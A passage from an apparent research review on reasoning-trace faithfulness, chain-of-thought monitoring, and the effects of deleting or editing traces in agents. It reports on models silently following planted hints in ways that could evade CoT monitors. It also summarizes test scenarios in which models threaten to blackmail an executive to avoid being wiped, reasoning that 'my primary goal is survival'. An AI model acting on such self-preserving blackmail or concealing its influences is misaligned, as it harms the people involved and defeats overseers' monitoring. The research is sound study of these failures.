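That result is impressive, but it depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. METR counted a trace as faithful in a "relaxed" sense if it either acknowledged the clue or contained every major step. In one of its illustrations, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 to get 23. This trace passes because it contains every major step, but it would fail the stricter test of mentioning the clue. The real models did not reliably pass that stricter test, even on complex clues.

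The lenient definition suits someone who monitors a model for bad behavior, since the steps reveal the behavior. An automatic detector that read only the problem, the trace and the output caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't. Detection isn't enough for an editor, because deleting the dream from the trace would leave the clue in the prompt, where the model could use it again. METR also wrote an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which favored open use of them.

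*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) repeated the experiment by Emmons and colleagues on 11 models from six families. The models answered multiple-choice science questions, each with a hint pointing to a wrong option. Simple hints gave the option's letter directly, while complex ones required a calculation to find it, such as converting X and D to numbers, adding them and taking the remainder after division by 4.

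All 11 models silently followed simple hints more often than they chose the hinted option without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, silent following was at most 5 points above the baseline, and models that used the hint worked it out openly. Dhoot notes that the experiment can't show whether models ignored complex hints because they couldn't decode them or because they were less willing to follow them.

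The differences between models may partly reflect how much of each model's reasoning the researcher could read. The traces for GPT-5.5 were presumably OpenAI's summaries, which can leave out a hint that the model did mention. Anyone can read gpt-oss-120b's full reasoning, which may be partly why it was among the most open about the hint.

Whether a task needs a trace also depends on the model. In Dhoot's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing anything down, but most of the other models couldn't. As models improve, fewer tasks will force them to write out their reasoning. But models that could have decoded a hint silently usually wrote out the steps anyway, concealing them in fewer than 30% of cases for every combination of model and task. That is reassuring as long as training doesn't change this habit.

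Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted mistakes in the traces of Gemma-2-9B and found the same dependence on difficulty. The mistakes led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on easy mathematics and 40.9% on hard reasoning problems. They stress that the test measures only whether the answer depends on the trace. A model that ignores a planted mistake may still have written an accurate account of how it reached its answer.

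### What a necessary trace can still leave out

The argument from difficulty has a gap, because a model may need its trace for the task as a whole without needing to write down every influence on the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) looked for unwritten influences in four open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, using hard classification problems. In one problem, the model reads a patient's details and laboratory values and picks one of ten thyroid conditions.

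The researchers kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace, which rules out the possibility that it had the answer ready and rationalized it. They then removed one detail from the prompt, such as the patient's sex, and compared up to 2,000 sampled traces with the detail and as many without it. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the detail and p₀ the share without it, then at least

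R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers depended on the detail. For example, if removing the patient's sex lowered accuracy from 50% to 40%, at least a fifth of the original correct answers depended on it. A faithful set of traces should therefore use the patient's sex in the reasoning at least a fifth of the time.

In the main experiment, with Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and a field recording a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The model almost never used either detail in its traces. Models often copied the patient's details at the start of a trace, but the automated judge counted a detail as used only if the model did something more with it.

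Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model works through the laboratory values in writing and adds the effect of the patient's sex only when it chooses the answer. They took traces that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, found the point where it had settled on a diagnosis, and revealed the sex only then. The effect was about 7% of its normal size, and about 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have acted while the model was writing the trace, by changing what it wrote without ever appearing as a reason.

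This is a bigger problem for editing than a plain omission. If the trace had a separate step about sex, a doctor could delete it, but the effect of sex is spread over many ordinary sentences about hormone levels, each of which may look fine.

The result comes only from models with at most 31 billion parameters, because the experiments needed about 5,000 hours of GPU time. A patient's sex is a legitimate clue to thyroid disease, so the model wasn't necessarily wrong to use it. The method can establish an influence across many traces, but not in an individual trace.

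These findings are compatible with METR's. A model needs several written steps to use a clue that requires solving a brainteaser, but it can lean slightly toward one diagnosis for women without writing any. Bürger and colleagues suspect that influences become visible once a model has to spend enough consecutive steps on them. That would fit both sets of results, but they haven't tested it.

### Whether readers can find the mistake

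Even if the cause of an error is in the trace, someone still has to find it. Hippo's users, who could edit a trace freely, often didn't know where to start. Four other studies measured how people read traces, and their results seem to conflict.

The most encouraging study is *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). In it, 125 undergraduates checked four- to seven-step worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. Some read plain text and others used one of three interactive displays. Participants whose display drew the steps as a graph of linked boxes judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for plain text. They identified the exact faulty step in 85.2% of cases, compared with 66.1% for plain text.

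The figure for finding the faulty step is more useful than the one for judging whether solutions were correct, because nine of the ten solutions each person saw were wrong. Someone who marked every solution as wrong without reading it would have scored 90% on judging, higher than any group scored. With only one correct solution per person, the study also provides little evidence about how often readers would "fix" a correct step. It reports the same test statistic for judging solutions, finding the faulty step and time taken, which is probably another copying error, but the separate comparisons between the graph and plain text still favor the graph on both kinds of accuracy.

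*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. In the study, 559 people each attempted ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right on only half of them. People who saw only the model's answers got 6.18 problems right on average. Those who also saw a summary of the reasoning got 6.11, and those who saw a full trace got 5.46. All three groups overestimated their scores, and the full-trace group did so the most, by 2.44 problems.

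The drop for full traces is hard to interpret. GPT-5 doesn't expose its full reasoning, so that group used gpt-oss-20b while the others used GPT-5. Participants in that group also had to press a button to see the model's answer. The comparison between summaries and bare answers is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. The summaries raised trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale but did not improve accuracy. How people used the traces may explain why. One participant "just followed exactly what it suggested". Of those who saw full traces, 35% mainly took their answers from the model, and only 21% worked out their own answer first and then compared it with the model's.

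*Seeing the reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of fact-checking with 68 participants, found that people trusted correct explanations more than incorrect ones and followed the advice more often when the explanation was correct. Wording that expressed certainty also made people trust the explanation and follow the advice more, while wording that expressed doubt reduced both. Showing the explanation at once, after a delay or on request made no significant difference.

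Bhambri and colleagues asked 100 people to rate whether a reasoning trace helped them understand why the model reached its conclusion. Four groups of 25 each read one kind of trace, and none were asked to find errors. Raters gave the short traces written by a program 4.86 out of 5 and the long traces from DeepSeek-R1 3.31. Yet in most of the models tested, training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces produced the most accurate answers, and training on the program's traces produced the least accurate. Such ratings measure only how clear an explanation is, because raters have no way to tell whether it describes how the model actually reached its answer.

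Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in the participants' tasks. The undergraduates knew that they were looking for a faulty step, and they could redo the arithmetic themselves. The people solving logic problems had a harder task, were not told to look for errors, and were reading a fluent argument. Format made a difference when it showed how the steps depended on each other, but not when it only changed when the text appeared. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) applies the same idea in an interface called ReasonDiag, which marks suspect steps and shows how an error spreads to later ones.

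The graph study resembles the situation of an editor working on a short calculation with a good display. The logic study is closer to that of an editor reading a long trace on an unfamiliar subject, who may become more confident without becoming more accurate. None of the four studies tested whether readers can notice a cause that the trace leaves out.

### Finding the cause outside the trace

How much an edit can fix depends on the kind of error. If a model makes a slip partway through a calculation too long to do without writing out the steps, the slip is probably in the trace and later steps probably depend on it, so correcting it there deals with the cause. But a model can decide to add sales tax without calculating anything, and the reason could be a line in the instructions, an earlier message or a habit from training. Replacing the words "add 8% sales tax" leaves that source in place,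 so the buyer can make a sensible correction, get the right total and still meet the same assumption two questions later.

To find the cause, someone would have to change the suspected source without editing the trace, as Bürger and colleagues did with the patient's sex. In the laptop case, that means removing the delivery address, having the model answer the original question a few dozen times, and comparing how often it adds tax with and without the address. A single new answer wouldn't be enough, because the model's answers vary between runs even when nothing is changed. If the address is responsible, that is the text to edit. But the buyer can't run this test, because only the developer can see or change the hidden instructions.

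## Does deleting earlier reasoning make later answers worse?

The developers who want reasoning returned unchanged expect later work to suffer without it, while the chat experiments suggest that models can do without much of what they wrote earlier. Those experiments mostly removed replies, so they don't settle the question for reasoning traces. Li, Jia and colleagues tested traces directly by deleting the reasoning from earlier turns and leaving every reply, tool call and tool result in place. Services commonly strip old reasoning when they pass a conversation from one company's model to another's, and the researchers wanted to know how much this harms later answers.

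They ran eight open-weight models on multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). In each task a user makes two to eight requests, and the model carries them out by calling functions, such as commands for moving around a file system. Some tasks withhold a function or a detail that the model needs. Five models attempted 794 tasks and three attempted 200, with three runs per task in each of these conditions:

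- Retention keeps all the traces.
- Cross-turn deletion removes the trace of every turn before the current one.
- Mid-session deletion removes the traces of the first 40% of turns, rounded down, and keeps the rest.

The model always kept its reasoning from the current turn, including anything it wrote between tool calls. The first two conditions therefore match the schemes Fireworks AI calls "preserved" and "interleaved". An automatic checker scored each session without information about the condition.

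If S is the percentage of sessions that succeed, a model's deletion sensitivity is

Δ = S(traces kept) − S(earlier traces deleted)

A positive value means that deletion hurts.

| Model | Retention | Cross-turn deletion | Mid-session deletion | Δ, from unrounded rates (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | 14.7% | +51.3 (47.2 to 55.3) |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | 6.3% | +16.5 (13.1 to 20.1) |
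| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | 23.8% | +1.3 (−1.3 to 3.9) |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | 15.4% | −0.1 (−4.3 to 4.1) |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 39.2% | −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | 36.2% | −0.5 (−3.2 to 2.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | 35.4% | −3.1 (−5.8 to −0.4) |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | 3.1% | −3.9 (−5.1 to −2.9) |

Baichuan-M2-32B succeeded in 309 of 596 sessions with its old traces and in 3 of 573 without them, a gap too large for noise to plausibly explain. GLM-Z1-9B also got much worse, falling from 109 of 567 sessions to 16 of 591. R1-Distill-14B did better without its traces, and that difference is also statistically clear, but the model failed at least 95% of the time in every condition, so it is weak evidence that deletion would help a model good enough to use. The other five differences are small.

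### Deleting only some of the traces

Li and colleagues also varied how much earlier reasoning they deleted for Qwen3-32B on 200 tasks. With 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% deleted, the model succeeded on 56.5, 53.0, 54.5, 56.0 and 55.0% of tasks. Deleting a random half had about the same effect as deleting a continuous half. They take this as evidence against the idea that traces work as a store of useful facts, because losing more facts should lower the success rate further. But even complete deletion barely affected this model, so the test could not show whether larger deletions do more harm. Baichuan-M2-32B would have been a more informative model to test.

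The mid-session results suggest that a small deletion can cause most of the drop in success. Because of the rounding, this condition removes nothing from a two-turn task and only the first turn's reasoning from a four-turn task, yet Baichuan-M2-32B's success fell from 51.8% to 14.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that the damage is concentrated in the early turns, but they never deleted only the later traces, so they can't show that early ones matter more.

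GLM-Z1-32B lost about 5 points from mid-session deletion but only 1.3 from deleting all earlier reasoning. A model may find it harder to continue a history in which only some turns contain reasoning than one with no old reasoning. That would matter to users who delete a single bad trace, because doing so creates a mixed history.

### Redoing the work, looping and giving up

Tool-call logs show very different behavior behind these scores. On one task, Qwen3-8B finished in 6 calls with its old traces. Without them, it reached the same plan and still succeeded, but took 410 calls. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model reconstructing the deleted reasoning. On another task, the same reconstruction took one extra call.

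R1-Distill-14B tended to loop. In one session under mid-session deletion, it listed the same directory 418 times. It repeated an exact call at least once in 16.8% of sessions with all traces kept, 22.7% with all earlier traces deleted and 66.4% with mid-session deletion. Baichuan-M2-32B more often gave up. On a task that it had completed in four calls, it changed directory once and stopped.

The success rate misses much of this repetition, because the checker gives the same credit for 6 calls as for 410. R1-Distill-14B's score even rose slightly in the condition where two thirds of its sessions contained repeated calls. The repetition rate is also imprecise, since it counts a session with one duplicate call the same as a session with hundreds. For the agent buying laptops, repeating a price lookup would waste time and money, and repeating a request for a quote would also annoy the supplier.

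### Whether the traces reached the model

The near-zero results may not be reliable, because Li and colleagues passed every conversation through the model's official chat template, which for Qwen3 and GLM-Z1 drops old reasoning by default. They don't explain how they kept the traces in the retention condition. If the template removed the traces for Qwen3, the model read the same text in both conditions. The flat scores would then be inevitable, and the jump from 6 calls to 410 would be ordinary variation between runs. But GLM-Z1-9B's success collapsed, so something did differ between its conditions, and the template problem can't explain the whole study.

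Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) obtained a different result for one of the same models on the same benchmark. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, they found that keeping old reasoning raised the multi-turn scores of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3 to 5%. The upper end of Li and colleagues' interval for Qwen3-8B is a benefit of 2.2 points. Differences in set-up could explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could shift multi-turn scores by about 3%, and that putting the whole history into one user message, with the same information, lowered them by 6 to 8%.

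Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) ran the best independent check on Qwen3-8B in *Computation, Not Memory*. They separated the effect of writing new reasoning from the effect of keeping old reasoning. Their agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally a message announced that a file's lock had changed without giving its new state, so the agent had to use the history to work out which files were locked. All the messages and commands stayed in the context.

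Without any reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks. When it reasoned before each command, this fell to about 2%, even though the software deleted each reasoning trace before the next command. Keeping the old traces lowered the rate by only another 0.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. The results for the newer Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern but were less precise.

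This makes Li and colleagues' result for Qwen3-8B more believable, since that model also reasoned afresh at every turn. But old traces helped more in longer sessions. When Mouseli and Moayedi doubled the length to sixteen commands, violations were 4.6% without the old traces and 1.7% with them. A model can apparently redo its reasoning easily when the history is short, but less reliably as it gets longer.

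### Scores and effort in coding agents

*The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) measures the extra work more clearly, using coding agents. The researchers ran two agents on 100 real software bugs, both with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each bug is a single request, so the deletions happen during a turn rather than between turns. The researchers deleted material either immediately or after the agent had taken two more steps, where a step is one call to the model and the tool results that follow.

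| Deletion | Mini-SWE-agent: bugs fixed | Change in steps | Trae agent: bugs fixed | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of five runs) | 72.6 | | 74.6 | |
| All reasoning, after two steps | 74 | +11% | 72 | −4% |
| All reasoning, immediately | 75 | +105% | 77 | +35% |
| All tool output, after two steps | 69 | +19% | 70 | +73% |
| All tool output, immediately | 14 | +476% | 0 | Reached the limit |

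Deleting the agents' old reasoning didn't reduce the number of bugs they fixed. But immediate deletion doubled the length of one agent's runs, and both agents reread files nearly twice as often. They also wrote more new reasoning per step, about twice the normal amount after delayed deletion and five times after immediate deletion. These results are much better evidence that the agents redid work than a single session with 410 calls.

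Delaying deletion by two steps removed most of the harm, so the most recent reasoning seems to matter far more than the rest. But Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues estimate that, under the usual discount for repeated text, deleting all reasoning after two steps raised costs by 44% for one agent and 22% for the other, because every change to the history forces the server to process the later text again at full price.

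### When the trace is the only copy

One reason a coding agent could manage without its earlier reasoning, while Baichuan-M2-32B could not, may be that the agent's conclusions end up in files. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* by restarting an agent from fixed points in its work. The agent scored 0.872 out of 1 with its full history, and the same with only its latest reasoning. Its score fell to 0.760 when only the latest reasoning was deleted, and to 0.675 when all of it was. In a separate test, deleting the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to disk left its score unchanged at 0.759.

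The same was true of tool output. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, the agent reran the command and got the same error. When the message stayed in the context, the agent went straight to fixing the code.

Deleting reasoning does less harm when the information in it also exists elsewhere. The agent buying laptops could work out again why it had rejected the cheaper supplier if it still had the deadline, because the delivery date remains in a tool result. It couldn't reconstruct an arbitrary choice, such as which of two equally good suppliers it had planned to contact first.

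Wang and colleagues also report that deletion improved performance, but their evidence is weaker. On 80 office, coding, security and web tasks, removing all old reasoning raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average score from 62.7 to 71.8. Most of the gain came from the security tasks, where the score rose by 23 points, while the coding score barely changed. Deleting only a random 5% of the reasoning also raised the average by 5.3 points and cut token use by more than half, which is hard to explain except as large variation between runs.

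Their own method deletes the four fifths of reasoning passages that are most predictable to a second model. It raised the average across all 260 tasks from 69.9 to 71.8. The whole gain again came from the security tasks. On the other 200 tasks, the average fell from about 76.5 to 72.1.

### Size and training

Model size doesn't predict the outcome. In Li and colleagues' study, the three models with 32 billion parameters had sensitivities of −0.2, +1.3 and +51.3 points. The smaller GLM-Z1 model lost far more than the larger one, but the two smallest models in the study, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, had very different results from each other.

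Training is a more plausible explanation, since a model that always saw its old traces in training may depend on them. MiniMax's M2 is consistent with this, as it scored lower without its old traces. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company designed the model to carry its reasoning forward. But there is no matching model trained without its old traces for comparison.

The GLM-Z1 models are evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis. In the model card *GLM-4-Z1-9B-0414*, the developers tell users not to save hidden thinking in the history, and the template enforces this. The model should therefore have been trained to work without old traces, yet its performance collapsed when Li and colleagues deleted them. The card for the larger model, *GLM-Z1-32B-0414*, contains the same instruction, but deleting the traces barely changed that model's performance. A template is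 only indirect evidence about training data, and none of these studies trained two otherwise identical models with and without old traces, so the role of training remains a hypothesis.

The models also differ in ways unrelated to retention. Baichuan AI's *Baichuan-M2-32B* is a medical reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B, so long sessions of file commands may be far from its specialty. inclusionAI's *Ling-flash-2.0* describes Ling-mini-2.0 as a language model and its sibling Ring-mini-2.0 as the thinking model, so Ling-mini-2.0's result of zero could mean that it wrote little reasoning to delete.

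Imitation might explain why some models stop reasoning after their earlier reasoning is deleted. In preliminary work for *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), ordinary models that were asked to think step by step stopped doing so after a few turns. The earlier turns in their context contained only short answers, and the models copied that format. Restoring the reasoning to the history fixed this. Baichuan-M2-32B may likewise have seen a series of bare function calls and produced another. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote more reasoning after deletion in the coding study, so imitation can't be a general rule. An easy test of whether it applies to Baichuan-M2-32B would be to compare the length of the model's new traces with and without the old ones in context.

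Li and colleagues recommend testing each model before deleting its reasoning, using 200 tasks with traces and 200 without. The idea is sensible, but the test is too small. By their own calculation, if a model truly loses 15 points without its traces, the test would lead an operator to keep them only about 17% of the time.

### Why the chat experiments differ

In the laptop conversation, deleting the replies removes the wrong total, while deleting only the trace keeps that total and removes the working that would show the tax. Deleting traces therefore can do little about context pollution when the reply already contains the error.

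The tasks also differ. In the chat benchmarks that favor deletion, the user's messages eventually contain the whole problem, whereas an agent's progress depends on its own earlier findings and decisions, which the user never typed. The effect varies between conversational tasks too. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), keeping the assistant's side of the history helped models remember minor constraints in one kind of task but misled them in another.

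Old traces can do harm. Huang and colleagues describe a faulty trace that persisted over several rounds until the model wrongly decided that a mathematics problem was impossible. The closest test of traces alone in ordinary dialogue is *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which Qwen3.8-Flash had to negotiate, persuade and give emotional support. Keeping its old traces slightly lowered the average result for three of the four outcomes. The differences in persuasion and social goals were no larger than the variation between runs, but the emotional-support score fell from 1.69 to 1.61 on a scale from 0 to 4. In price negotiation, keeping the traces improved the buyer's margin from 0.51 to 0.57, where 1 means getting the target price and 0 means meeting the seller halfway.

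The format of the conversation made a bigger difference. When Chen and colleagues presented the same dialogues as a series of tool calls and kept the old reasoning, all four results were better than in either ordinary version, and the negotiation margin reached 0.73. They didn't test the tool format without the old reasoning, so it is unclear how much that reasoning contributed. The result still suggests that a model may use old reasoning well in the format where it learned to do so and poorly elsewhere, which could partly explain why studies of agents and studies of chat get different results.

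### Testing the deletions that users make

All these experiments delete reasoning by rule, removing everything, a fixed share, or whatever a program selects. A user who instead removes one trace because it contains a mistake might avoid most of the harm by leaving the useful parts alone, but might also remove the only record of a decision without realizing it. A good test would let people choose what to delete, then compare their choices with random deletions of the same length from the same conversations.

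It would also need to separate the effects of traces and replies by testing four versions of each conversation: both kept, only traces removed, only replies removed, and both removed. Every version should keep the tool results, since losing them does so much damage. Mouseli and Moayedi came closest to this when they had their models choose the next command without reasoning first. With only the old commands and messages in the context, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 21 of 400 decisions. Adding its old replies, most of which contained a short note about its reasoning, reduced this to 6, and adding the full traces reduced it only to 5. In that small task, the notes in the replies already contained nearly everything useful.

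The evidence on agents is also limited to open-weight models, several of them from 2025. None of these studies tests the effect of deleting reasoning traces from GPT-6.2 or the current Claude models. Outside researchers could run part of the experiment now, because OpenAI and Anthropic both let developers leave out whole blocks of reasoning from earlier turns in at least some conversations. They would have to count tool calls, tokens and repeated actions as well as correct answers, since a strong model may be able to redo the lost work and still answer correctly.

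## Does the model follow a rewritten step?

Many models can redo the work lost when a trace is deleted, but rewriting a step works only if the model builds on the new text. Two studies of open-weight reasoning models seem to conflict on whether models do this. In one, sentences that researchers wrote into a trace had almost no effect on the model's final decision. In the other, one short inserted passage made models leave out items they otherwise included in over 99% of their answers.

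For the laptop buyer, the first result suggests that replacing "add 8% sales tax" could have no effect. The second suggests that the model would follow the new step whether or not it was right.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) tested whether on-policy edits, which the model could plausibly have written itself, work better than off-policy ones.

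In their main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him. The researchers inserted a sentence that might deter this, such as "But is that ethical?" or "Not sure," and let the model continue. They ran the same kind of test on whistleblowing.

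The researchers wrote the off-policy sentences themselves or took them from other models' traces or the same model's traces in other runs. To get on-policy sentences, they cut the trace at a chosen point and resampled, having the model write the next sentence many times. A program then kept the versions that expressed the intended meaning, such as doubt, and the model continued from one of those.

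All three kinds of off-policy sentence barely changed how often models chose blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior.

The researchers also looked at the 128 characters on either side of each inserted sentence and recorded whether the model ignored it, acknowledged it but carried on as before, or changed its plan.

| Scenario and reaction | Handwritten | From another model | From another run | Resampled |
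|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: ignored | 24.5% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 11.4% |
| Blackmail: acknowledged | 10.7% | 9.7% | 10.3% | 21.1% |
| Blackmail: plan changed | 64.7% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing: ignored | 14.0% | 25.7% | 17.8% | 7.1% |
| Whistleblowing: acknowledged | 7.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 78.5% | 70.5% | 77.8% | 87.4% |

Models ignored off-policy sentences at least about twice as often as resampled ones, but they still changed their plans after most off-policy sentences. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones but did not change the final decision.

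One of the paper's examples shows how both can be true. Just after the model notes that only Kyle can start the wipe, the researchers insert "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then considers telling others about Kyle's affair so that the company removes him first. The model changes its plan, but not in the way the researchers wanted, because a vague doubt gives it a reason to do something else without specifying what.

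Resampled sentences may work better for reasons other than familiar wording. They often refer to something specific, while a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" could refer to anything. In one trace, after the model speculates that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, the resampled sentence is "However, that's speculative." Resampling also produces doubts only at points where the model sometimes expresses doubt, so part of the effect may come from inserting them where it was already close to changing course. Macar and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate these explanations. They did have an agent write the inserted sentences with access to the model's word probabilities, but those sentences still had less effect than resampled ones.

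The pattern partly reversed on mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Models ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. They changed their approach after 64.7% of handwritten sentences and 55.1% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its surroundings. Resampled sentences still scored highest on a separate 0-to-5 scale of how much the reasoning changed, at 3.84 against 3.49 for handwritten ones. A buyer's correction to a sum resembles these problems more than the blackmail scenario, so the near-zero effects in that scenario are a poor guide to what the correction will do.

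### Ideas that return after an edit

A model can also accept an edit and then restore the old idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues measured how often this happens by removing a sentence, letting the model continue, and looking for a later sentence with a similar meaning. If they found one, they cut the trace there and let the model continue again. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it took until the idea stopped reappearing.

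They then used this procedure to correct an earlier measure of how much a sentence matters. The simple version compares the model's final decisions with and without sentence Sᵢ:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)]

Here p(A) is the distribution of decisions with the original sentence Sᵢ, and A′ is the decision after the model has written a replacement Tᵢ with a different meaning. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The stricter version counts only runs in which neither Tᵢ nor any later sentence repeats the meaning of Sᵢ (Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i).

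All kinds of sentence in the blackmail traces looked about equally important under the simple measure, but sentences that set out a plan looked more important than the rest under the stricter one. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds and had an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003. Deleting the most alarming sentence in the trace would therefore have changed the decision very little. The model might have written the plan again if it had been deleted.

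Some influences are spread across a model's reasoning, so there is no single sentence to rewrite. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They selected 40 questions on which the hint made a wrong answer more likely, and for each one a reasoning trace that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then deleted the hint from the prompt, kept the beginning of the trace, and had the model finish it 100 times. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Deleting a misleading line from the prompt therefore does not fully remove its influence if the reasoning that followed it stays.

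### An instruction placed in the trace

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) got very large effects with text they wrote themselves. They wrote 50 requests, such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", that models almost always answer with a list containing one particular item. They then inserted a hint to avoid that item into the model's thinking section, and the model continued reasoning before it wrote the list.

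The hints were either extreme or plausible. Extreme hints gave hatred of humans as the reason, as in "I must avoid Einstein because HE IS A HUMAN." Plausible hints gave a milder reason, such as pseudo-scientific groups having co-opted Einstein's name. Three open-weight models answered each request 100 times without a hint and 100 times with each kind, for a total of 45,000 answers. The table shows the share of answers that included the expected item.

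| Model | No hint | Extreme hint | Plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% |

The exact size of some of these effects is doubtful. An appendix gives a median drop of 58 points for Qwen3-8B with plausible hints, and if that is right, the average drop can't be as high as the 86 points in the main results. Every version of the figures still shows a large effect.

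DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B followed the extreme hint more often than the reasonable-sounding one, even though they would be very unlikely to write the extreme hint themselves. This is evidence against the idea that models disregard text simply because they wouldn't have written it. However, the extreme hint is also more forceful, using "must" instead of "should" and repeating the order at the end, which may explain some of the difference.

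A more likely explanation is that the hint is an instruction, and models are trained to follow instructions. In a case study with DeepSeek-R1, Hao and colleagues put a similar hint about Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, the system prompt or the thinking section. The model left Lincoln out of its list of important presidents each time. One example can't establish the explanation, but it shows that such an instruction can also work outside the thinking section.

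The task also makes the hint easy to follow, because a list of great scientists has no single correct version and nothing in the prompt requires Einstein to be on it. The model might be less likely to follow an instruction to get a sum wrong or to contradict a document in the context. The hint also worked somewhat less well when the list was longer. In a smaller test, plausible hints reduced how often the item appeared by 63 points in lists of five and 48 points in lists of eight, while extreme hints reduced it by 86 and 70 points, respectively.

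### When a trace conflicts with the evidence

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested that kind of contradiction using questions that require combining facts from several passages. They replaced the correct answer throughout the evidence to make a second version. In one case, they changed the birthplace of Jimmy Fallon, an American television host. A model wrote a trace r₀ from the original evidence E₀ and a trace r₁ from the edited evidence E₁. The researchers then swapped the traces, so the model had to answer from E₀ with r₁, or from E₁ with r₀.

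The experiment compared two ways of getting the answer. In continuation, the old trace sits in the model's thinking section after the evidence, and the model gives a short answer immediately. In a separate call, the trace is part of a new user message, the evidence comes last, and thinking is off. A variant of the separate call put the trace last instead. The table shows how often three open-weight models followed the current evidence on two sets of questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

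| Questions and model | Continuation | Separate call, trace last | Separate call, evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| HotpotQA, Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 28.8% | 60.1% |
| MuSiQue, gpt-oss-20b | 11.8% | 41.8% | 62.1% |
| MuSiQue, Gemma4-E4B | 9.5% | 22.9% | 59.5% |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-14B | 10.7% | 13.5% | 40.7% |

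In continuation, the six models tested repeated the old trace's conclusion in 65.6% to 87.0% of conflicts. They did so even though they had written the traces from a different context, which makes the traces off-policy by Macar and colleagues' definition.

A deletion test would not have revealed the difference between the two methods. When the trace and the evidence agreed, removing the trace reduced accuracy by amounts that differed by at most 4.7 points between the methods. How much a model benefits from its old reasoning therefore does not reliably predict whether it will follow that reasoning when something else in the context contradicts it.

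The end of the trace has most of the influence. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, keeping only the last line gave accuracy within 2 points of the full trace. Cui, Hooi and colleagues had found something similar in a small test for *Process or Result?* (2025). They changed digits in the final results of a trace but left the steps correct, then pasted the trace into the prompt as the model's "previous thought". Models including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 often adopted the wrong number.

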